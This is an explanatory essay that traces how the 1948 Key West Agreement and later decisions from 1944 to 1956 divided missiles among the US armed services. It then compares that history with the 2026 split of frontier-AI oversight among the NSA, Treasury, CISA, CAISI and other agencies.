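# Dividing oversight of frontier AI between agencies: lessons from the Key West Agreement and the division of missiles

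## What the Key West Agreement said and what it left out

The Key West Agreement is the common name of a 1948 paper that divided military tasks among the US armed services. Its drafters had to decide how to divide responsibility for technology that crossed the services' existing boundaries, chiefly long-range aircraft and, to a lesser extent, guided missiles. Deveraux (2021), in *Whose Role Is It Anyway?*, a thesis on the services' later rivalry over missiles, describes this as an enduring problem for any military organization, which has to exploit new technology without paying for the same work twice. Civilian government now faces a similar problem with artificial intelligence.

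An agency's jurisdiction is the range of matters on which it has the authority and duty to act. A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. It is not built for one particular task, so the same model can find flaws in a bank's software, answer a virologist's questions and draft a contract. Those activities may well fall within the jurisdictions of different agencies. The aeroplane posed a similar difficulty on a smaller scale. It could scout for a fleet, support infantry or destroy a distant factory, so more than one service had good reasons to want it.

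### Why Forrestal called the conference

Before 1947 the Army and the Navy belonged to separate departments that each answered directly to the President. A non-binding 1927 paper, *Joint Action of the Army and the Navy*, described what each service did. Two of its five pages already covered the functions of the air components, according to *Evolution of Department of Defense Directive 5100.01* (Eilon, Lyon and colleagues, 2020), a Defense Department history of these rules. The Second World War then brought long-range aircraft and the first guided rockets. President Truman told Congress in 1945 that the boundaries between the Army's battlefield and the Navy's had been "virtually erased" (quoted in Deveraux).

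The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the services' senior officers, began work on a new division of responsibilities in August 1945 but disagreed about its basis. The Army and its air arm wanted to divide by weapon and by medium, with virtually all aircraft going to an air force, seagoing forces to the Navy and ground troops to the Army. The Navy, which stood to lose its aircraft and its Marines, wanted to divide by objective, so that each service could own whatever its task required. The chiefs gave up in June 1946. The parallel with AI is an inference, but oversight of frontier models seems to involve much the same choice. One agency could take all frontier models, whatever people use them for, or each existing agency could take AI within its own field.

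General Norstad, from the Army's air arm, and Admiral Sherman drafted a compromise executive order in January 1947. Congress then took up the National Security Act, which created the independent Air Force and placed the three services under a Secretary of Defense. The Navy's supporters in Congress added protections for naval aviation and the Marine Corps to the bill. Nobody revised the draft order to match, and on 26 July 1947 Truman signed the act and issued the order as Executive Order 9877.

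The two texts conflicted on points the services cared about, and each service relied on the passage it preferred. The order confined naval aircraft to reconnaissance, antisubmarine warfare and the protection of shipping, while the act covered naval aviation in general, including land-based aircraft. The order let the Navy run its own air transport only for internal administration and on routes of no interest to the other services, but the act allowed it any transport essential to naval operations.

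Competition for money made this worse. For fiscal year 1949 the Bureau of the Budget cut $1.5 billion from the Air Force's request, while the Navy was planning a 65,000-ton carrier that could launch aircraft weighing up to 100,000 pounds. Air Force leaders saw the ship as the start of a second strategic air force. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Establishment* (1957), an account sympathetic to the Air Force and adapted from its own history, the services knew that their futures depended largely on how the government split the defence budget.

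James Forrestal, the first Secretary of Defense and a former Secretary of the Navy, at first left the services to settle the matter themselves. In January 1948 he circulated a revised order, but none of the three service secretaries would approve it. A committee of three officers then worked through February on a replacement, and the paper it delivered on 8 March was full of split opinions. The officers disagreed over whether carrier aircraft should take part in strategic bombing, and whether the Army or the Air Force should have primary responsibility for land-based air defence. *The Key West Agreement*, a short encyclopedia entry by Rearden, gives equal weight to a third dispute, over the size and capabilities of the Marine Corps.

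Forrestal took the chiefs to Key West, Florida, from 11 to 14 March. He opened by saying that the Air Force should have primary responsibility for strategic bombing but could not use it to deny the Navy an air arm. He also said that the Navy should not build a competing strategic air force and that the Marine Corps should accept a limit on its size. The chiefs drafted a paper on that basis and refined it in Washington on 20 March. Truman revoked Order 9877 on 21 April, and Forrestal issued the paper the same day as *Functions of the Armed Forces and the Joint Chiefs of Staff*. It was formally a directive from the Secretary, approved by the President. Two Air Force generals, Spaatz and Norstad, had complained almost as soon as Forrestal returned from Florida that the press release overstated the extent of agreement.

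### Primary and collateral functions

The paper lists primary and collateral functions for each service. A primary function is a task for which one service is chiefly responsible. A collateral function is a task in which a service supports another service's primary function, using forces it has raised for its own. For example, antisubmarine warfare is a primary function of the Navy and a collateral function of the Air Force. Air Force aircraft are to join in whenever this would make the whole effort more effective, but the Navy remains responsible for it.

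One sentence in the opening principles lets a service cite a collateral function as a further reason for forces it has already requested, but not as the basis for requesting more. The Air Force could tell Congress that its bombers would also be useful against submarines, but it could not request an extra squadron to hunt them. As an illustration, the same rule applied to AI would let a drug regulator lend its biologists to another agency's test of a frontier model, but would not let it use that help to justify setting up a second testing laboratory.

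In practice the rule was fairly permissive. According to a memorandum of the oral agreements made at Key West, the conferees assumed that the Navy's own needs and a ship's potential contribution to strategic air warfare might together justify a new large carrier. This arguably kept to the letter of the rule, because the Navy had already stated its requirement for the carrier. But it also let the Navy argue for its most expensive ship partly by citing its usefulness for the Air Force's task.

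In the principles, Forrestal and the chiefs aimed to prevent both "unnecessary duplication or overlapping" among the services and "gaps in responsibility". These aims partly conflict. If services help with one another's tasks, fewer tasks go undone, but more than one service acquires the means to do them. Assigning each task to only one service removes the overlap, but leaves no other service prepared to do a task that its owner neglects. The conferees accepted some overlap because they found that they could not define every responsibility precisely enough to eliminate it.

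Historians disagree about whether they accepted too much. Eilon and colleagues think the paper reinforced the services' independence, which it was meant to overcome. They quote the historian David Johnson, who saw in it a virtual guarantee of "at best, duplication of effort and, at worst, incompatibility". Johnson points to a clause, among the functions common to all the services, that lets each of them conduct research and develop and buy weapons for its own tasks, coordinating with the others in matters of joint concern. Deveraux finds the naval provisions similarly loose because they let the Navy conduct whatever air operations a naval campaign requires, a phrase it could read as broadly as it liked. Rearden, who is less critical, credits the paper with a framework for resolving disagreements. He blames the continuing rivalry on tight budgets, since no service would readily give up or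 share a task that supported its claim to money.

The text supports the critics on one point in particular. The rule on collateral functions prevents a service from expanding by asking for forces to do another service's job, but it does not prevent a service from defining its own job broadly. Deveraux shows that the Army later did this with missiles, by applying its responsibility for land combat to weapons of longer and longer range.

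### Guided missiles in the text

The assignments that later mattered for missiles concern bombing and air defence. The Air Force is responsible for strategic air warfare and, under policies that the Joint Chiefs set, for defending the United States against air attack. The Army's primary functions include organizing, training and equipping antiaircraft artillery units, and it must supply forces for the country's air defence as joint doctrine requires. An antiaircraft missile could be seen as an improved gun, which would suggest giving it to the Army, or as a fighter without a pilot, which would suggest the Air Force. The agreement contains no rule for choosing between them.

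The Key West Agreement assigns no missile programs, although people often credit it with giving long-range missiles to the Air Force and short-range ones to the Army. It mentions guided missiles only in its glossary, which defines air defence as measures against hostile aircraft or guided missiles once they are airborne. Separate decisions between 1944 and 1956, some of them made before the agreement, divided America's own missiles among the services.

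The chiefs were not fighting over missiles in March 1948. According to *How the Air Force Got the ICBM* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2005), early atomic bombs weighed five tons, far too much for any missile expected at the time, and a warhead that flew 5,000 miles might land 75 miles from its target. In 1947 the Air Force cancelled the project that eventually led to its first intercontinental missile, and one of its generals, Thomas Power, predicted that only subsonic bombers would carry out long-range bombardment for the next ten years.

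Immaturity cannot fully explain the omission, though, because the paper also fails to settle who should control nuclear weapons, which already existed and were a source of dispute between the services. Forrestal had to reconvene the chiefs that August at Newport, Rhode Island. There, as Eilon and colleagues describe, the Navy accepted temporary Air Force control of the military's atomic weapons organization, and the Air Force recognized the Navy's need for such weapons. The Key West drafters divided missions, mostly left each service to find the weapons for its own, and allowed for later reassignment as technology changed.

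Some of the confusion about missiles may come from the name. Charles Wilson, President Eisenhower's Secretary of Defense, revised the agreement in October 1953 and reissued it in 1954 as a numbered directive. Eilon and colleagues note that the revised version was still called the Key West Agreement, so a writer who cites "Key West" for the rules of the mid-1950s may mean the later version.

The common account also has a better basis, because the 1948 paper did help the Air Force's claim to missiles. Its glossary defines strategic air warfare largely by purpose, as the progressive destruction of an enemy's capacity to make war through attacks on vital targets such as factories, power systems and transport. That purpose doesn't require a pilot, so once a missile could reach a steelworks on another continent, the Air Force could argue that it did the same job as a bomber and belonged in the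 same service. Air & Space Forces Magazine concludes that Key West strengthened the Air Force's case.

It did not make the case conclusive, because the same definition is limited to "air combat and supporting operations", and an Army officer could reasonably doubt that firing a rocket from a field was air combat. The Army could also point to its own section of the paper, which gives it the primary interest in "all operations on land". It continued to argue that any missile launched from the ground should belong to the ground forces. Late in 1948, after both conferences, Forrestal wrote in his first annual report that the services still disagreed about "who is to be the user of air power". Nine years later, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, the Air Force's historians raised the question again for guided missiles, asking both who was to develop them and who was to use them.

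## How missiles were divided between the Army and the Air Force, 1944 to 1956

By then, the government had answered both questions several times, using a different test almost every time. The first answer dates from October 1944, three years before the Air Force became a separate service. The rivals were then two parts of the Army, the largely autonomous Army Air Forces (AAF) and the Ordnance Department, which supplied the Army's guns and ammunition.

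Germany had brought two kinds of missile into use that year. The V-1 was a small pilotless jet that needed its engine and wings to stay in the air. The V-2 was a ballistic missile. Its rocket engine drove it to great height and speed and then cut out, and the missile coasted to its target much as a shell does. The AAF, which had experimented with pilotless aircraft for years, quickly built a copy of the V-1. Ordnance was working on rockets. *Development of the Corporal*, an Army history (Bragg 1961), dates Ordnance's first research contract with the California Institute of Technology to May 1944. So each organization already had a program to defend when the Army first divided responsibility for missiles.

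### Wings and steering, 1944 to 1946

On 2 October 1944 General Joseph McNarney, the Army's Deputy Chief of Staff, made the Army Air Forces (AAF) responsible for developing all missiles launched from aircraft and certain missiles launched from the ground, according to Neufeld (1990), an official Air Force history of ballistic missiles. Ground-launched missiles seem to have been divided by how they flew. Those that relied on wings for lift went to the AAF, and those that relied on momentum stayed with Ordnance. General Norstad objected to a limit of this kind, arguing that the AAF should be free to obtain any weapon, "whether aerodynamically sustained or self-propelled in flight".

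McNarney's test was easy to apply because an engineer could settle most cases by looking at the design. But the test didn't depend on what a missile was for, so two missiles that could hit the same factory might belong to different organizations if only one had wings.

Norstad's objection led General Eisenhower, the new Army Chief of Staff, to order a review in February 1946. General Spaatz, who took command of the AAF in March, wanted it to control all missile development. He argued that missiles needed autopilots, remote controls and airfoils, all of which the AAF already developed and bought. He also warned that if the dispute within the War Department continued, the Navy might take over missile development unopposed. Ordnance refused to give up missiles that could manoeuvre in flight.

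In April the AAF offered a compromise that divided requirements and development separately. The AAF would write the requirements for air-launched missiles and for ground-launched missiles meant for strategic attack or air defence. The Army's ground forces would write them for close-support missiles and unguided air-defence rockets. The AAF would develop any weapon that could be steered in flight, and the Army's supply organization, which included Ordnance, would develop the rest. To demonstrate its skill, the AAF planned to fly a B-29 bomber 1,000 miles by remote control. After some delay, the War Department rejected the offer.

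The AAF nevertheless got much of what it wanted. *The United States Air Force* (Wolf, 1987), an official collection of documents on that service's tasks, records that on 7 October 1946 the AAF received responsibility for developing guided missiles for a second time. An agreement from the following year describes this responsibility as covering missile research and development for the Army as well as the Air Force. The 1946 assignment therefore did not divide development by kind of missile.

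### Artillery or pilotless aircraft

Major General Henry Aurand, an Ordnance officer, became the Army General Staff's director of research and development in the summer of 1946. He thought missiles were basically rockets, and that the Army Air Forces had a doubtful claim to them because its concern was with pilots and missiles had none.

The Army came to base its claim to all ground-launched missiles on the broader argument that they merely extended artillery. Neufeld reports that it was still maintaining this in mid-1953. An Army editorial quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine applied the argument to everything from antitank rockets to intercontinental missiles, and urged soldiers to "constantly reiterate that guided missiles and rockets are artillery". The argument has some merit, because artillery had been gaining range for centuries without ceasing to be artillery, and it isn't obvious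 at what range responsibility should pass from gunners to airmen.

The airmen thought of missiles as pilotless aircraft, which was a fair description of much of what they were building. The Snark, their favoured long-range missile of the late 1940s, had a turbojet engine and a 42-foot wingspan and looked like a fighter. Air & Space Forces Magazine recounts that in 1951 the Air Force gave its missiles aircraft designations. The Snark became the XB-62, an experimental bomber, and an air-defence missile called Bomarc became the XF-99, an experimental fighter. Atlas, a ballistic missile, became the XB-65.

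Air Force officers disagreed about whether guided missiles were just another type of aircraft. Colonel John Sutherland, who worked on missile operations at Air Force headquarters, argued that they were and that they needed no special handling. Lieutenant General Earle Partridge, who ran the service's research command, asked how anyone could say this of a weapon that was expected to carry a hydrogen bomb more than 5,000 miles. They were arguing about how the Air Force should organize itself, and neither wanted to give missiles to the Army. But if Partridge was right that missiles were something new, their resemblance to aircraft was a weak reason for any service to own them.

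Each comparison fits some missiles. A short-range ballistic rocket behaves much like a shell, and the Snark behaved much like a bomber. The intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), with a range of about 5,000 miles, is harder to classify because it flies like a shell but does the work of a bomber. On physical resemblance alone, the Army arguably had the better claim to it. The Air Force's stronger argument was about the missile's purpose, and the next division was based on purpose.

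### Dividing by target, 1947 and 1948

When the Air Force separated from the Army in September 1947, the two staffs negotiated a long set of agreements on which service would keep hospitals, weather forecasting, the military police school and other functions. General Eisenhower forwarded the agreements on 15 September. A short passage covers the command and use of ground-launched missiles. Its heading describes the terms as "No Change in Present Agreements", so the services had settled them earlier.

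The passage, which Wolf reprints, divides surface-to-surface missiles by target. The Army got tactical missiles, which could support land operations by hitting targets whose destruction would have "a direct effect on current Army tactical operations". The Air Force got strategic missiles, which were designed for targets whose destruction would have no such effect and that bombers would normally attack. The agreement also relied on the need to coordinate Army missiles with artillery fire and close-support aircraft, and strategic missiles with bombers.

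The surface-to-surface clause expressly excludes pilotless aircraft, and Air & Space Forces Magazine lists them among the weapons that the Air Force received. So, at least for some missiles, having wings still affected which service got them.

For missiles fired at aircraft, the services used a different distinction. Area defence intercepts attackers far from any one site, and point defence protects a particular city or installation. The 1947 agreement gave area defence to the Air Force and gave the Army "security-missiles" designed to support its own tactical operations. Historians often summarize the Army's share as point defence, which is less exact. A missile battery protecting an armoured division clearly fit the agreement's description, but one protecting Chicago would plainly be point defence without supporting the Army's tactical operations.

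A separate clause left the Air Force responsible for missile research and development on behalf of both services. The Army could therefore have the right to use a tactical missile but depend on the Air Force to develop it. This arrangement lasted less than a year, and on 19 July 1948 the Air Force lost its responsibility for developing missiles meant for Army tasks. The change brought missiles into line with the Key West paper, which three months earlier had let every service develop weapons for its own functions.

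The 1947 test suited the services' existing work better than a test based on wings, since it assigned missiles by what they would accomplish. But the result depended on how large the Army thought its battle was. Hitting a railway junction 50 miles behind the enemy's front might well affect the fighting that week. Hitting one 400 miles back might also affect the fighting if the Army expected a deeper battlefield and a longer battle. The agreement gave no distance at which the effect on Army operations would stop being direct.

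### The replacement test, 1949 and 1950

Louis Johnson, who succeeded Forrestal as Secretary of Defense, put the question to the Joint Chiefs in a memorandum of 25 May 1949. After several months of study, they agreed on 17 November to tell him that it was "impracticable at this time" to divide responsibility for the entire guided missile field. As a general rule, each service would use missiles to the extent that its assigned functions required.

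They did divide the categories that were developed enough to show how the services would normally use them. In most of these categories, a missile went to the service responsible for the existing weapon it would "supplement, extend the capabilities of, or replace".

| Type of missile | What it supplements, extends or replaces | Service responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Surface-to-air | Antiaircraft artillery | Army and Navy |
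| Surface-to-air | Fighter interceptors | Air Force and Navy |
| Surface-to-surface | Artillery or naval guns | Army and Navy |
| Surface-to-surface | Support aircraft | Air Force and Army |
| Surface-to-surface, from ships | Naval aircraft | Navy |
| Surface-to-surface | Other Air Force aircraft, such as bombers | Air Force |
| Launched from aircraft | No replacement test | Air Force and Navy |

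Under the test, the Snark, for example, belonged to the Air Force because it would replace bombers in carrying a warhead to another continent. Nike, an Army missile for shooting down aircraft from the ground, replaced antiaircraft guns, so it stayed with the Army. Nobody had to decide whether a missile was a kind of aircraft or a kind of shell. The Chiefs could also leave the existing division of guns and aircraft alone, which was presumably part of the appeal.

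The assignments overlapped when a missile could replace more than one existing weapon. A 150-mile Army rocket, for example, would extend the capabilities of artillery, which made it the Army's. But it would also do the work of the aircraft that attack targets near the battlefield in support of ground troops, and the Chiefs had assigned missiles that replaced those aircraft to the Air Force and the Army jointly. The word "extend" also set no limit on range, so it covered even a 1,500-mile rocket. The Chiefs qualified every assignment with a phrase such as "as required by their functions", so doubtful cases led back to the Key West paper, which could not settle them.

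One could infer a replacement test for AI from the missile rule, though no one proposed one in 1950. A program that read X-rays in place of a radiologist would go to whichever agency already oversaw medical devices. A frontier model has no single predecessor, so under this test it would go to several agencies, much as the 150-mile rocket went to two services.

The services were soon arguing over what the rule meant. In December 1949 Johnson told Stuart Symington, the Secretary of the Air Force, to review every missile project, and Symington appointed a board under his assistant Harold Stuart. The Air Force complained to the board that the Army and the Navy were illegally developing surface-to-surface missiles with ranges beyond 500 miles. It argued that these were strategic weapons and so belonged to the Air Force. Neither the 1947 agreement nor the Chiefs' November paper set any range limit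 for surface-to-surface missiles, so the Air Force was using a number in place of a judgement about what the missiles were for.

Neufeld describes the board's report as a complex document with long lists of disagreements. The services agreed on only two points, the running of test ranges and the revival of a joint group on requirements. Johnson considered bringing in an outsider to impose order, but Symington persuaded him to let the Joint Chiefs try again.

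The Chiefs' second paper, dated 15 March 1950, kept the replacement test and reviewed the services' 24 missile projects one at a time. Johnson approved it on 21 March. The only project it moved between services was Lacrosse, a land-to-surface missile that went from the Navy to the Army. The Marine Corps kept in touch with the work because it might want the missile for landings. The Chiefs recommended ending or cutting back several other projects. In Wolf's reading, the paper left the Air Force with sole responsibility for missiles designed for strategic bombardment.

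At least one of the Chiefs' project decisions did not last. They marked the Army's Corporal E, a ballistic missile that had flown 63.5 miles in a 1947 test, "Discontinue". According to Bragg's chronology, Ordnance had chosen it in 1949 for development into the first American tactical guided missile. Ordnance kept funding it and signed a contract for a complete missile system in January 1951. The first Corporal battalion went to Europe in February 1955. The outbreak of the Korean War in June 1950, which loosened military budgets, may explain why the project survived. Corporal was well within the Army's share under any of the tests, so the Air Force had little reason to dispute the Army's claim to it.

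### Wilson's memorandum of November 1956

By the mid-1950s, hydrogen warheads had become light enough for a ballistic missile to carry. In 1955 the Defense Department confirmed that the Air Force was responsible for managing the ICBM program. Responsibility for the intermediate-range ballistic missile (IRBM), with a range of about 1,500 miles, was still unsettled.

The Army wanted an intermediate-range ballistic missile (IRBM). According to *Jupiter SM-78 Weapon System*, a history of the missile the Army developed for this purpose, its commanders had for years expected to fight on a deep battlefield, which required a long-range missile. Secretary of the Army Wilber Brucker defended this view before the National Security Council in November 1955. The next day the Joint Chiefs told Secretary of Defense Charles Wilson that the country urgently needed an IRBM but that they could not agree which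 service should have it. In 1956 the Army laid claim to missiles with ranges of up to 1,500 miles.

The Army's reasoning fits the earlier rules well. If the battlefield is several hundred miles deep, a target that far away can directly affect Army operations, as the 1947 agreement required. A missile that reaches it can also count as extended artillery under the 1950 test. Deveraux criticizes the Army for stretching its land-combat function in this way, but the wording of the rules left room for the Army's interpretation.

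On 26 November 1956, Wilson removed most of that room by fixing the depth of the battlefield. He first defined a combat zone for Army aircraft that extended no more than 100 miles beyond the line of contact with the enemy and normally about 100 miles behind it. He then applied the same distances to missiles. The Army could develop surface-to-surface missiles for use against tactical targets up to 100 miles beyond the front. Its launchers would presumably be behind the combat zone, about 100 miles to the rear of the front, so the missiles' design range was limited to about 200 miles.

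The 200-mile limit thus applied to the missile's total flight, and Wilson assumed that half of it would be over friendly ground. He based the figure on where the Army would fight and put its launchers, not on how far rockets could fly, since the Army was already developing one with several times that range.

Wilson gave the Air Force the use of land-based IRBMs and the Navy the use of ship-based ones. He told the Army not to plan to use any missile with a range beyond 200 miles. As a result, the Army was developing a missile, Jupiter, that it was no longer allowed to operate.

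The Air Force also stood to lose from the memorandum. If Army missiles were going to hit targets near the front, the country might need fewer aircraft for that purpose. Wilson asked the Joint Chiefs to recommend how many of the Air Force's tactical wings he could eliminate.

For air defence, Wilson again distinguished between area and point defence, though he admitted that nobody could define the two "with precision". He explained the difference partly by where a missile got its guidance. An area-defence missile might be based far from what it was protecting, so it would normally take its guidance from a wide network of radars and computers that tracked the attackers continuously. A point-defence missile would use a radar near its launch site. Wilson made the Army responsible for developing, buying and manning land-based point-defence missiles, which then meant two versions of Nike and a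 land-based version of the Navy's Talos. He gave the Air Force the same responsibilities for area defence, which meant Bomarc.

He also wrote that the technology of the day justified developing point-defence missiles with a horizontal range of about 100 nautical miles (115 ordinary miles). He based this figure on a judgement of what a missile guided by local radar could usefully do in 1956, whereas he had derived the 200 miles from a map of the battlefield. Better radar might therefore change the point-defence figure.

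The Chicago battery shows how much the Army's position had improved. Under the 1947 agreement, the Army could claim only missiles that supported its own tactical operations, so a missile for defending an American city seemed to belong to the Air Force. The replacement test favoured the Army because such a missile did the job of an antiaircraft gun, and Wilson's rule assigned it to the Army outright.

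### Why the same question kept coming back

Air & Space Forces Magazine counts at least three occasions, in 1947, 1950 and 1955, on which the government gave long-range missiles to the Air Force. The Army kept contesting the result, partly because the decisions addressed different questions. Those of 1944, 1946 and July 1948 were about who would develop missiles, while the 1947 clause on targets was about who would use them. A service that had been denied the use of a type of missile could still develop it, then point to a promising design when the question of use came up again.

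The missiles also changed faster than the rules. Wolf attributes the lack of a clear division before 1950 mainly to uncertainty about what weapons the development programs would produce. The Chiefs had good reason to call a full division impracticable in 1949, because the hydrogen warhead that later made long-range ballistic missiles attractive did not yet exist, and a precise rule would have been largely guesswork. The vaguer rule they adopted could cover weapons nobody had foreseen, but each new weapon gave the services something else to argue about.

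AAF leaders recognized soon after the war that their organization's long-range future lay in guided missiles. In 1951 someone in the Army predicted with satisfaction, in a memorandum left behind after a meeting, that an Air Force without missiles would be "another Transportation Corps in 15 or 20 years". The Army had similar fears for itself. Time attributed the Army's interest in missiles to the budget, since it would struggle to justify a ground force of 1.5 million if countries were going to fight by exchanging hydrogen bombs. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Army's Atomic Dilemma* concluded that all three services now wanted a strategic air capability of some kind. Johnson had said in 1949 that the services disagreed mainly over the division of money. That seems right, but money alone does not explain why they argued over missiles in particular. Missiles were the one major weapon that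 each service could plausibly describe as a better version of something it already owned.

The people who made these decisions rarely presented them as final. The Chiefs made their 1949 assignments subject to periodic review, and in March 1950 they promised to review the whole program every year. Wilson wrote that the services' basic roles needed no change and that he was only clarifying them. His ban on Army planning for longer-range missiles applied "at this time", and he let the Army keep making limited feasibility studies of missiles with ranges beyond 200 miles.

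## Which United States agencies oversee frontier AI in 2026

Wilson's memorandum of November 1956 usually made clear which service would operate a given missile. The nearest equivalents for frontier AI are two documents that President Trump issued in the first week of June 2026, but they settle less about which agency is responsible for what. Executive Order 14409, which the Federal Register published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), mainly concerns the hacking ability of new models and the defence of American computer systems. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) mainly concerns how the armed forces and intelligence agencies use AI themselves.

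The order came after Anthropic, a leading American AI developer, announced in April that its new model Mythos was exceptionally good at hacking. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks the same day, according to *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a guide to the new assignments by Horizon, an organization that places technical specialists in federal offices. Treasury had done very little on AI policy before then, and this history helps explain why it now has a large share of the work.

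### One model's path through the executive order

Suppose a developer has nearly finished a model that may be better at hacking than any earlier one. The government first needs a way to measure this. The order tells three agencies to develop a classified benchmark, a standard set of tests that allows comparison between models:

- the Treasury;
- the National Security Agency (NSA), the signals-intelligence and cybersecurity agency within the defence department;
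- the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the part of the Department of Homeland Security that helps defend civilian networks.

They also have to decide how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", the category that qualifies for early government access.

The order assigns both the benchmark and the arrangements under which companies disclose their models to all three agencies, and names no leader among them. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for Congress, lists each task with a lead agency first. It puts the NSA first for the benchmark, where it doesn't mention Treasury, and Treasury first for the disclosure arrangements. This may be a good guess at who does the work.

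The NSA Director decides what counts as a covered model. The Director must consult the National Cyber Director, who advises the President on cybersecurity, the President's science adviser, the director of CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials. The wording is not entirely clear on whether the NSA Director only sets the general threshold or also rules on each model. Horizon interprets it to mean that the Director rules on each model. Either way, the NSA makes the final decision, and its Director need not consult the Commerce Department or the Treasury, which helped to build the benchmark.

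The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. An earlier draft allowed 90 days, according to Lawfare, a publication on national security law. The order doesn't name the agency that receives the model, only "the Federal Government", which also helps the developer choose the trusted partners. The NSA is a likely recipient because it needs test results to make its determination, but that is an inference.

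If the model is good at finding flaws in widely used software, someone has to check those flaws and get them fixed. The order gives this job to a clearinghouse that Treasury runs in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the NSA and CISA. Its tasks include keeping organizations from duplicating each other's scans and deciding which repairs are most urgent. The administration announced the clearinghouse in late July as Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* describes it as already operating by then, with support from the Pentagon and Homeland Security.

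According to *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026), a guide by the law firm K&L Gates, Gold Eagle collects reports of flaws that AI has found and passes selected ones to an existing platform at Carnegie Mellon University, which coordinates their disclosure. Another law firm, Faegre Drinker (2026), reported in September that commentators doubted both Treasury's authority to coordinate this work and the university centre's capacity to handle so many reports. The Congressional Research Service notes that Treasury had not specifically requested fiscal year 2027 funding for the clearinghouse.

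The table sets out the main assignments, with the last three rows taken from NSPM-11.

| Task | Who is responsible | Who is consulted |
|---|---|---|
| Build the classified cyber benchmark | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | National Cyber Director, science adviser, Commerce's standards institute |
| Determine what counts as a covered frontier model | NSA Director | National Cyber Director, science adviser, CISA, other defence officials |
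| Design the voluntary access framework | Treasury, NSA and CISA jointly | National Cyber Director, science adviser, Commerce's standards institute |
| Receive models and help select trusted partners | "The Federal Government" | Nobody named |
| Run the vulnerability clearinghouse | Treasury | National Cyber Director, NSA, CISA |
| Strengthen the defence of civilian federal systems | CISA | Budget office, National Security Adviser, National Cyber Director |
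| Help companies protect advanced AI | Defence, Energy, Director of National Intelligence, NSA | Science adviser |
| Write test methods for AI in national security | Defence through the NSA, Director of National Intelligence | Science adviser and National Cyber Director review them |
| Analyse threatening foreign AI | Director of National Intelligence | Other intelligence agencies coordinate |

The order divides work on a model mostly by stage, whereas the missile decisions of the 1950s gave whole categories of missile to one service or another. The NSA, Treasury and CISA can therefore all work on a single model within a few weeks, without anyone having to assign it to one of them.

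The documents also differ in whom they bind. Wilson could tell the Army to stop planning for a missile, and the Army had to obey. The order binds agencies, but developers can choose not to take part. The NSA Director must decide which models are covered, but the order gives the Director no authority to obtain a model from an unwilling company. One clause expressly rules out reading this part of the order as authority for a mandatory licence or permit. The Congressional Research Service warns that gaps could open if major developers decline to take part.

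OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through something like this process before the framework existed. On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released it only to a small group of trusted partners and told the government who they were. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the program is voluntary in name only, because Commerce had just used export controls against two Anthropic models and OpenAI would have noticed. How much this influenced OpenAI can only be inferred. The approval also has no clear basis in the order, which gives no agency the job of approving a launch.

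### Tasks outside the review of new models

CISA is responsible for much of the practical defensive work. It issues binding directives to civilian agencies on protecting their systems and expands programs that supply AI-based defensive tools. It also helps state and local governments, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities obtain these tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. CISA is short of staff for this work. Horizon reports that the agency lost about a third of its staff in a year and was on its third acting director.

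NSPM-11 also directs the NSA, through its AI Security Center, to join the defence and energy departments and the Director of National Intelligence in forming partnerships with willing companies to protect the companies' technology. One concern is distillation, in which a rival trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. The partnerships may include vetting staff, securing data centres and joint exercises in which testers attack an AI system to find its weaknesses. Agencies must coordinate their dealings with companies, but only "when practicable".

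The memorandum also gave the NSA and the Director of National Intelligence until early October to submit standard methods for testing AI used in national security. These tests are meant to determine whether an AI system is fit for government use, while the order's benchmark measures how dangerous a company's model might be, whoever uses it. If a company offered the same model to the Pentagon and the public, the government would have reason to test it under both the memorandum and the order.

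The Energy Department has no task in the executive order. Under NSPM-11, it applies AI to national security through the Genesis Mission, its AI-for-science program, and helps plan secure computing facilities and a test range for national security AI. Its laboratories may matter more than these tasks suggest, because Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia have classified facilities and specialists in chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. Horizon thinks the laboratories could plausibly take on some model evaluation if the Commerce Department does less of it.

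Neither document assigns a task to Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security, which administers export controls, but the bureau supported the department's action against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order. Both documents preserve agencies' existing legal authority, so an agency that neither mentions may still have considerable power over a frontier model.

Formally, the White House offices mostly give advice. The Office of the National Cyber Director is consulted at nearly every step of the order, and Horizon reports that it led much of the drafting with only a few dozen staff. The science adviser, Michael Kratsios, is consulted on the benchmark and leads the planning of computing facilities under NSPM-11 jointly with the budget office, which also looks for grant money to support research on finding software flaws.

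### How CAISI lost its central position

Until June, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) was the government's main point of contact for developers who wanted their models tested. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards and measurement agency. CAISI began in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute, according to Knowledge Hub Media's *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With Google DeepMind, Microsoft, and xAI*. In 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the institute access to major new models before and after release.

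Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026. By then, CAISI had renegotiated the two earlier agreements to reflect the Trump administration's policies. NIST announced that the Commerce Secretary had named CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact within the U.S. government" for testing commercial AI. Experts from the defence, energy and homeland security departments joined CAISI's evaluations through the TRAINS Taskforce.

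This arrangement was fairly close to the Key West paper's distinction between primary and collateral functions, though nobody seems to have modelled it on that paper. CAISI was chiefly responsible for testing, and other departments contributed staff they employed for their own work.

About a month later, the executive order put the NSA, Treasury and CISA in charge of the new benchmark and reduced NIST's role to being consulted. NSPM-11 doesn't mention Commerce, and Trump did not address it to the Commerce Secretary. Horizon reports that the limited role surprised some observers, given CAISI's experience. But the executive order didn't cancel CAISI's agreements, so developers could still send CAISI their models.

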